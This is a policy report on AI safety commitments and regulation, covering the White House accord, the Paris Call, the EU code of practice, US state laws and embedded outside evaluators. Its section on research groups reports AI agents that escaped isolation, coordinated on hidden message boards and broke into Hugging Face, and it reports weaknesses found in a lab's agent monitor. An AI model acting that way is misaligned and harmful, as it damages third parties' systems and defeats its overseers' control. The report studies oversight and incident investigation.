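The accord's best feature is who signed it. Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman's deputy and Amodei rarely agree on anything about AI, and Zuckerberg could say with some justification that the leaders of "every major American lab" had accepted internal controls and several layers of review. A modest common minimum changes little at strong labs such as Anthropic, which might have done these things anyway, but it could change a good deal at labs with further to go, such as Nvidia. According to METR, Nvidia's safety framework has no capability thresholds and xAI's has no schedule for its tests.

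Coverage is still incomplete. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges but not the September 2026 one, and a pledge by American companies does not cover Chinese ones.

Shrikanth Narayanan, an engineering professor also at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord balances regulation with the flexibility that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. His argument has merit because nobody knows yet how best to monitor a thousand cooperating agents, and a detailed rule written in September 2026 might have locked in a bad method. The same flexibility lets a careless company do little, so it is an advantage only if somebody tightens the text as methods improve.

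Basu reads the accord's line about future laws or regulations as preserving the possibility of a tougher federal regime. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, seemed to consider the job done, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

The December meeting is some evidence for Amodei's reading. The signatories began with a text that had no dates and agreed on five dated tasks within 65 days, without legislation from Congress. Johnson had said in September that agreement on legislation was "elusive" and that technology had overtaken the House's own earlier proposals. A bill would very likely have taken longer. Still, all five tasks concern teams, processes and meetings. Nobody has yet used the accord to settle a question on which the labs disagree, such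 as when a model is too dangerous to release.

### The Paris Call

Macron instead accepted fewer leading labs in exchange for a pledge with more duties. He had raised the subject with political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. About 50 people took part in his follow-up meeting on 9 November, many by video link.

The companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish news report based on a statement by the Canadian prime minister's office. Several do not compete to build the most capable general-purpose models. For example, Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models. Four civil-society groups also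 signed: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri.

*Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, lists the duties in the French presidency's summary. Developers promise to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate them, have a way to interrupt a model, and strengthen their internal oversight. Together with governments and researchers, they will create a common framework for evaluating models, drawing on an existing international network of government AI institutes. The tests will cover whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and ways people could lose control of a model. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard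 format and collect them in one public repository.

All signatories also promise better early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. Governments take on their own duties, which is unusual in these pledges. They plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, even when it crosses borders.

The promises of a public repository, incident reports and the ability to interrupt a model have no equivalent in the White House accord. The repository, which is still only a plan, could be especially useful because outsiders could compare labs on the same test. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French summary sets no timetable or penalties, and nobody has announced dates like those of 3 December.

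### Who stayed out of the Paris Call

Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, as BetaKit reported. Nvidia and xAI did not sign either, so Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both 2026 pledges.

Several governments took part in the meeting but did not sign. Eight foreign leaders joined Macron, but those of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone are not on the list of signatories. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part. *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, found no official representative of the European Union on the list of participants, although the EU makes many of the rules for its members.

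BetaKit's report includes no explanation from Google, Meta, or the US or Chinese governments. Britain and Japan gave no explicit reasons, but their leaders' statements suggest some. According to Libnanews, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to pursue international standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation but said countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

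The American government's refusal fits Trump's opposition to new rules. It is less clear why Google and Meta stayed out. Both signed in Seoul, so they cannot object to international pledges in general. They may have followed their government's lead, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are also American and signed. They may also have objected to the added duties, since a company that accepts a private audit may not want its test results in a public repository beside those of its rivals. The call remains open, so either company could still join.

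## Voluntary codes and policies that laws give force

Neither the White House accord nor the Paris Call sets a penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Some lawmakers have tried to add consequences without writing every technical rule themselves. The European Union had experts draft a code that companies can follow to show they comply with its AI Act. California and New York instead require each large lab to publish its own safety framework and follow it.

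### Drafting the EU code

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so Article 56 requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that fill in the details. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the codes cover transparency, copyright, and the classification, assessment and reduction of systemic risks.

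The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and opened the work with an online meeting on 30 September. Nearly 1,000 people attended, from labs, companies that build on their models, universities and civil society (European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024)). A public consultation received 427 submissions. The Office set up four working groups, one for transparency and copyright and three for safety, and appointed independent experts with no financial interest in the outcome to lead them. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) puts the number of experts at 13. One was Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist.

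These experts wrote and published a draft, discussed it with the working groups, collected written comments and revised it. The first draft appeared in mid-November 2024 and drew 354 responses in about two weeks. The second followed on 19 December and drew 336, and the third came out on 11 March 2025. In each round the experts also held separate workshops for model developers, whom the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls the "main addressees" of the code. The final version was due on 2 May but came out on 10 July (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was adequate.

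The process took a little over nine months, not much longer than ISO's three voting periods alone. It was fast partly because the participants did not have to agree. A lab could object to a clause but could not block it, as it might be able to under ISO's definition of consensus. However, any lab could refuse to sign the finished code, so the drafters had a reason to consider the labs' objections.

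The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) builds on earlier voluntary standards. It lists the Seoul commitments among its sources, and its drafting plan suggests the if-then formula from the labs' policies. The code requires each developer of a high-risk model to adopt a "safety and security framework". A talk on the code, *The EU Code of Practice*, treats this as another name for the policies that labs already had.

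### What changed between drafts

Three provisions show how much the text moved.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether the lab followed its own framework | Every year, with the result going to the board | No separate check, though updated reports on a model must cover the point | At least every year, listing any breaches and the reasons for them |
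| Updating the risk report on a released model | At least every six months | When the risks have materially changed | When the risks have materially changed, and at least every six months for a lab's most capable models |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Reporting channels and "appropriate" protections | A commitment not to retaliate, and a yearly reminder of any AI Office mailbox for complaints | Not retaliating is one example of a healthy "risk culture" |

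The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed the yearly check. Its notes explain that many participants, "in particular providers" (the developers), had complained that the check would create too much paperwork for too little safety. They strongly preferred assessments that respond to material changes over assessments at fixed intervals. The draft also clarified that reports on models did not need an update every six months.

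The developers kept only part of what they had won. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) restores the yearly check and calls for a plan to fix any problem that could lead to further breaches. It also restores the six-month rule, but a lab can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. It is unclear who persuaded the drafters to restore these rules.

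Participants had often asked which existing standards they could use to show compliance. The third draft let a company satisfy the clause on dividing responsibility for risk by following any of several general standards, including ISO 31000 on risk management. The final version of that clause drops the list and describes the roles a company should fill, including a senior risk manager who does not also run research or products.

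In the final text, a commitment not to punish whistleblowers became one item in a list of examples, though a separate EU directive still protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Under the first draft, labs would also have published their frameworks and risk reports with sensitive parts removed. Under the final text, they publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office still gets the full versions.

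The rules on outside testing, by contrast, became much more precise. The first draft called for "sufficient" independent testing but did not specify when it was appropriate. The final text requires it unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the lab cannot find a qualified evaluator. To use the second exception, a lab must search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and must treat the lack of outside testing as added uncertainty when it judges the risk. Evaluators should get enough computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. Labs may not store or analyse what evaluators type without the evaluators' permission. The White House accord, written 14 months later, contains none of this detail.

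### Why a company signs a code it may refuse

The AI Act binds labs whether or not they sign the code, so signing mainly changes how a lab proves that it complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the AI Office concentrates on whether signatories follow the code. A company that does not sign must report what it does instead and explain why this is enough, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to test its models.

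Refusing to sign the code doesn't free a company from it. If the company submits a comparison of its own measures with the code, its lawyers must go through the text clause by clause and justify each difference. A signatory can skip that work, but under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

A company that signs the code can withdraw at any time and can decide whether to sign any new version. The AI Office also said that it would at first treat signatories that had not yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith.

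### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Anthropic but not the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The lower number does not necessarily mean that any company withdrew.

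xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code* quotes its explanation that other parts of the Act and the code are "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions are "an over-reach". xAI must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on copyright and transparency.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. According to Euronews, it argued that the rules would hold back innovation and that Europe was on "the wrong path on AI". Meta had signed the Seoul commitments and would later sign the White House accord, neither of which had a regulator behind it. Google signed the code but later stayed out of the Paris Call, which was only a pledge. Two companies' choices are weak evidence, but Google's fits the idea that companies have an added reason to sign when there is a legal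 duty behind the text.

### What changed on 2 August 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes that enforcement starts only in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply.

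A lab with a turnover of €20 billion might sign the code, then release a new model without outside testing or any attempt to find an evaluator. In 2025, the AI Office would only have discussed this with the lab. Now the Office can ask for the lab's records, and if it finds that the lab failed to assess the model's risks as the Act requires, the fine could reach €600 million. The lab could still argue that its internal tests met the legal duty, because the Commission punishes breaches of the Act and not of the code, but it would have to explain why it hadn't done what it promised when it signed.

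The Commission's enforcement powers also give weight to the code's deadlines for reporting incidents. A company must send a first report within two days if its model contributed to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The Hugging Face break-in would probably fall under the five-day rule, but it happened a few weeks before the Commission could enforce the code.

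### State laws in America

American states have mostly made the labs' own frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish a framework, follow it, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar requirement and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits.

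| Law | Element with a voluntary precedent | Where it appeared earlier | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks | The labs' policies from 2023; the Seoul commitments | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published frameworks; sharing information about risks | The same policies; the White House commitments of 2023 | Incident reports within 72 hours, against 15 days in California for most incidents |
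| Illinois, SB 315 | Outside checks on whether a lab keeps its word | METR's 2023 proposal; Anthropic's promise of a yearly outside review | A duty that does not depend on each lab's goodwill |

The rules on incident reporting draw the least on the labs' voluntary standards. Such reporting is not among METR's nine elements, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers only warnings between companies, so lawmakers had to add the deadlines.

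A weakness of laws like California's SB 53 is that labs still write the text that the state enforces. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. The law required it to publish the new version and give its reasons, but not to keep the old promise. Penalties may encourage labs to promise less. A lab that pledges to test every model for 60 days but stops after 50 risks a fine, while a rival that pledged only "appropriate" testing does not.

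The EU code offers more protection against labs writing weak frameworks. It requires a signatory's framework to be at least "state of the art", so the AI Office can object to one that falls short, even if the lab follows it. The EU's fines are also much larger. California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in every half hour.

### The Australian plan

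Australia has announced a law but not yet written one. On 10 November 2026 its government said it would legislate mandatory protections for all frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

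- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

The published frameworks come from the labs' practice and the Seoul commitments. Labs had also promised security controls and outside testing in earlier pledges. The Paris Call, which appeared a day before the announcement, contains similar promises but is unlikely to be the source, because a parliamentary committee had already recommended all six duties in a letter of 12 October.

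The demand for rapid notification has a more local cause. On the same day, the government released the recommendations of its review into the OpenAI agent that had entered a government health website. The review called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and made 18 recommendations, which the government accepted. One was to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents.

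The government has not said which companies count as "frontier", what an independent evaluator may see, what "rapidly" means, or when the law would take effect. It has also not settled whether a company's incident report could later serve as evidence against it. The committee and the review both favoured some protection against this, since companies would otherwise have a reason not to report incidents.

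### Preparation for law, or law written by the firms?

METR hoped in 2023 that voluntary policies would serve as practice for regulation, and there is a good case that they did. Several labs had written frameworks before the EU's experts began drafting, so the experts could see which duties were workable and where the wording was vague. A statement in *AI Act Documents*, a collection by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, describes the safety chapter as the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards, though it also refers to "difficult trade-offs".

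A less flattering reading is that the largest firms wrote the rules that now bind them. Developers had their own workshops during the drafting, and signatories now have a taskforce with the AI Office that helps decide how the code applies in practice. The code's glossary defines "best practice" as what developers of the riskiest models accept as best. If all of them tested their filters for only two days, a lab could argue that two days was best practice. Many clauses guard against this by requiring the state of the art instead, but the definition still gives the firms some influence over how strictly they are judged.

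The drafts don't support the stronger charge that the developers controlled the text. If they had, the yearly check on their own compliance would not have been added. The developers did better on provisions that benefit people other than the regulator. The final text is weaker than the first draft on publication and whistleblowers, though nobody has shown that the developers were responsible.

The labs' influence is clearer in the decisions that lawmakers left to them. Under both the EU code and SB 53, each lab defines its own levels of risk and decides how much is acceptable, just as it did in its voluntary framework. METR notes in its template that the code prescribes neither the risk levels nor the protections that go with them. Lawmakers had a respectable reason, because in 2025 nobody could have defended a single numerical threshold for every model. As a result, two labs can both obey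 the law while one releases a model that the other would hold back.

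## What research groups contribute

The EU code and the American state laws leave each lab to write its own safety framework. Small research groups outside the labs have done much of the work of figuring out what a good framework contains and how to tell whether a lab follows it. They draft texts, test safeguards, investigate accidents and propose laws, and in 2026 some of their staff began working inside the labs.

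### A framework that any lab can copy

A lab could almost publish METR's template safety framework as its own. METR wrote it from the perspective of a hypothetical frontier developer, as a series of promises about what "we" will do. The August 2025 edition combines the safety chapter of the EU code with practices from existing frameworks, and the November edition adds California's SB 53. Notes in square brackets mark what a lab must supply. METR released the text under a Creative Commons Zero licence, so a lab can copy any passage without permission or credit.

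A lab starting from nothing could borrow a good deal from it. The November edition contains a timetable for testing a model during development, with quick tests each time the effective computing power behind the model doubles, after each later stage of training, and before the lab gives more teams access to the model or gives the model new tools. The August edition contains a sample threshold for hacking, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The lab must protect such a model's weights from most malicious attackers before developing it, and check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities.

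An eight-hour challenge is much easier to check than a word such as "significantly". But METR warns that its sample safeguards may be insufficient. In the November edition, METR adds that it does not believe the template is state of the art or that it reduces risks to acceptable levels. The EU code requires a state-of-the-art framework, so a lab that copied the template word for word might fail to meet the code, even though METR based the template on it.

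It is hard to know whether any lab has copied the template, since the licence does not require labs to say so. METR's influence is easier to see in the scaling policies that followed its 2023 proposal. The template could still matter in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If several labs adopted the same passage from the template, it might eventually count as one of those practices.

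In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four labs' models under identical conditions. It found that some safeguards were far easier to defeat than others, and proposed a minimal standard made up of defences that labs already use.

### What METR could examine after the Hugging Face break-in

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

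METR and OpenAI agreed in advance on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

| | What METR could examine | What it could not examine |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Earlier incidents in training, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
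| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR could run | The main model in the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board | Anything else on OpenAI's systems, unless OpenAI agreed to share it |
| Behaviour | What the agents did, their reasoning, and whether they colluded or hid their actions | Whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances |
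| Causes and remedies | Whether the test contributed | How the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate |

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit by METR. METR pointed out gaps in the data in its early drafts, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the first visit, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the last visit, it had a much fuller set, which covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR got better evidence by writing down what was missing, although OpenAI could have declined to provide it.

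The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these analysis agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that they had lied. METR is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

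METR also could not investigate whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, claiming that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A full investigation of the kind METR has proposed would look for the training runs that reinforced the behaviour and check whether the lab's fixes dealt with the cause. METR expects this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

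Despite the investigation's limits, OpenAI drew on it for its own technical report. METR did not see that report in advance and has not vouched for it.

### GovAI's proposals on incident reporting

METR could investigate only because OpenAI invited it. In a policy brief of 18 September 2026, GovAI recommended that the law require independent investigations of serious incidents. It pointed out that the public had learned about the summer's incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had broken into, and the labs' announcements. Mandatory reporting had not revealed them, although several jurisdictions already had it.

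The brief makes seven recommendations. The right-hand column applies each of them to the Hugging Face case.

| GovAI's recommendation | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Make labs report near misses | OpenAI researchers told METR that models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The break-in happened during a test, and OpenAI had not released the main model |
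| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI chose the investigators and agreed the questions with them |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI said that its models were responsible |
| Specify what data labs must keep | Most of the transcripts METR received lacked a small part of the agent's activity |
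| Try out "safe harbours", which protect labs that report early and candidly | A lab that reports its own failure may be handing evidence to someone who wants to sue it |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that labs carry them out, and share the lessons | METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's plans, and EU rules do not require labs to share lessons routinely |

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

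GovAI's first recommendation conflicts with the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 advice to leave near misses mostly to voluntary channels. The message boards are evidence for GovAI's position. A rule limited to actual harm would not have covered them, because a message board harms nobody by itself, but hundreds of agents used one to coordinate an attack two months later. The Forum's concern about trivial reports is still reasonable. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for this one set of experiments, and a lab working at that scale could have near misses every day. A workable rule would have to define which near misses are serious enough to report.

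Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's RAISE Act for applying only to models that take a great deal of money and computing power to train, because agents can do damage with smaller models that anyone can download. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They also argue that the act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they want standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest.

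GovAI's brief has had little time to change any law. The closest match so far is the Australian review's recommendation to consider compulsory reporting. Their similar conclusions may be independent, since both documents respond to the same summer of incidents.

### Embedded evaluators

Until 2026, labs mostly treated outside assessment as optional. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes it as a way to confirm or supplement a lab's own tests "where appropriate". An embedded evaluator works inside the lab and can see much more, including how a model behaves during training and what staff think of the model.

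*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, by Soni and Mehraj, describes a pilot review that METR and Redwood conducted at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each group sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The researchers found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they did not verify this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

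Anthropic promised more ambitious, employee-like access in September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November.

| Lab | Evaluator | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
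| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | The chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | A narrow review |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Saved versions of the model, and records of its behaviour and monitoring, from that run |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Six staff for four months, with selected models, data and employees |
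| OpenAI | Transluce, a non-profit research lab | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | "Deep access", which Goodfire has not defined |

METR has the broadest access at Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's staff have company hardware and office space, but they are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic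 encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Anthropic compares this to regulators stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is too favorable to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose its inspectors or dismiss them.

METR is so far the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators on the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those on the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after its current review.

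OpenAI has not yet matched the access Anthropic gives assessors or fulfilled its own chief executive's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR therefore has a broad view of Anthropic but sees only a single training run at OpenAI.

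Limits on conversations with staff are another weakness. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Assessors can, however, ask to speak to employees who have not been approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

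Publication terms also vary. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was internal. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

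Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four assessments but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which makes them evaluations rather than audits. OpenAI nevertheless says they support its commitments under the White House accord. This is easy to argue because the accord uses the phrase "auditor or evaluator".

These programmes are too new to have changed a published framework. Their best result so far is that OpenAI repaired its monitoring system after the summer pilot. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week assessment with a longer one in early 2027, using broader access, but have not settled the details.

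### Comments, meetings and people who change jobs

Research groups also influence texts by commenting privately on drafts, though there is no public record of most of these comments. OpenAI has acknowledged that it wrote its rules for embedded assessments with input from the assessors. In August, OpenAI in turn suggested changes to METR's report on the break-in, and METR revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

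Some groups have organised to agree on terms before they negotiate with a lab. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it had at OpenAI. Government institutes have also each written guidance on a shared problem. According to UK AISI, a Canadian paper on what evaluators should disclose argues for as much transparency as possible while withholding details that would help attackers. A French paper covers what to test first when time and money are short.

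People also carry ideas between organisations. Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* recounts that Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, after three years as a researcher there, to found the group that became METR. She thought that a neutral outside body should develop evaluations and that she could argue for safety more effectively from outside. Holden Karnofsky contributed to METR's 2023 proposal and later joined Anthropic. Governments have brought in outside experts too, as the EU did with Yoshua Bengio for its code.

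These moves give evaluators a better understanding of how labs work. They also create conflicts of interest, since an evaluator may hope for a job at the lab or have friends there. Labs, in turn, fear that an evaluator will take their secrets to a rival. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include a section on conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods.

### How independent are the evaluators?

METR and Transluce do not take payment from OpenAI for their assessments, but they accept computing resources because analysing frontier models at this scale is very expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits in its six days on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI will likewise cover Transluce's computing costs and provide its equipment.

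Other evaluators have closer ties to the labs they evaluate. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded evaluation by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

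An evaluator that refuses a lab's money still depends on the lab for access. METR is unusually frank about this. It disclosed that when it wrote about the break-in, it knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. Its admission is probably a reason to trust METR more, but other evaluators are likely to feel the same pressure.

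Labs can also make their own staff afraid to help outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Evaluators who depend on conversations with employees will learn less if those employees are afraid.

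The easiest remedy for selective access is to give outside evaluators a right to publish, including a right to describe what the lab withheld. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Transluce, for example, will publish what it requested from OpenAI, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If Transluce asked for ten sets of test results, received seven, and found nothing alarming, a report that left out the three refusals would make OpenAI look safer than the evidence allows. In October, METR asked all labs for similar openness, private interviews with staff, and timely publication.

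Rules about conflicts of interest would deal with cases like Accenture's. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accreditation could enforce this rule if labs had to choose evaluators from an approved list, though much would depend on who approved them. A later section covers the labs' own plan for certifying auditors.

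Pooled funding would make evaluators only partly independent of the labs. If six labs each paid $10 million a year into a common fund and an independent board assigned the work, a lab could not punish a critical evaluator by cutting its pay. More groups could also do this work, since few can afford to refuse payment. But the lab could still restrict the evaluator's access, as OpenAI can with assessors it does not pay.

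Only a legal right of access would let METR write a harsh report without worrying about whether the lab would invite it back. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. If labs would not grant this voluntarily, the commenter thought legislators should consider requiring it for sufficiently severe incidents. GovAI has also called for mandatory investigations.

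## Why competing labs hold back from agreeing

Even if evaluators had a legal right to access every lab, the labs might not agree on a common standard. A lab that adopts one pays for the testing and loses time, while much of the benefit goes to others, including its rivals. Its decision therefore depends partly on what it expects those rivals to do.

### A two-lab example

Suppose labs A and B are each deciding whether to adopt a burdensome standard, such as two months of outside testing before every release. The numbers below, invented for illustration, show how good each outcome is for A. B faces the same choice.

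| A's choice | If B adopts | If B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 3 | 0 |
| Hold out, first version | 4 | 1 |
| Hold out, second version | 2 | 1 |

In the first version, a lab that holds out while its rival adopts the standard gets 4, because it reaches customers two months earlier. Whatever B does, Lab A does better by holding out: it gets 4 instead of 3 if B adopts, and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. B reasons the same way, so they end up with 1 each, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a lab that was certain its rival would adopt would still hold out.

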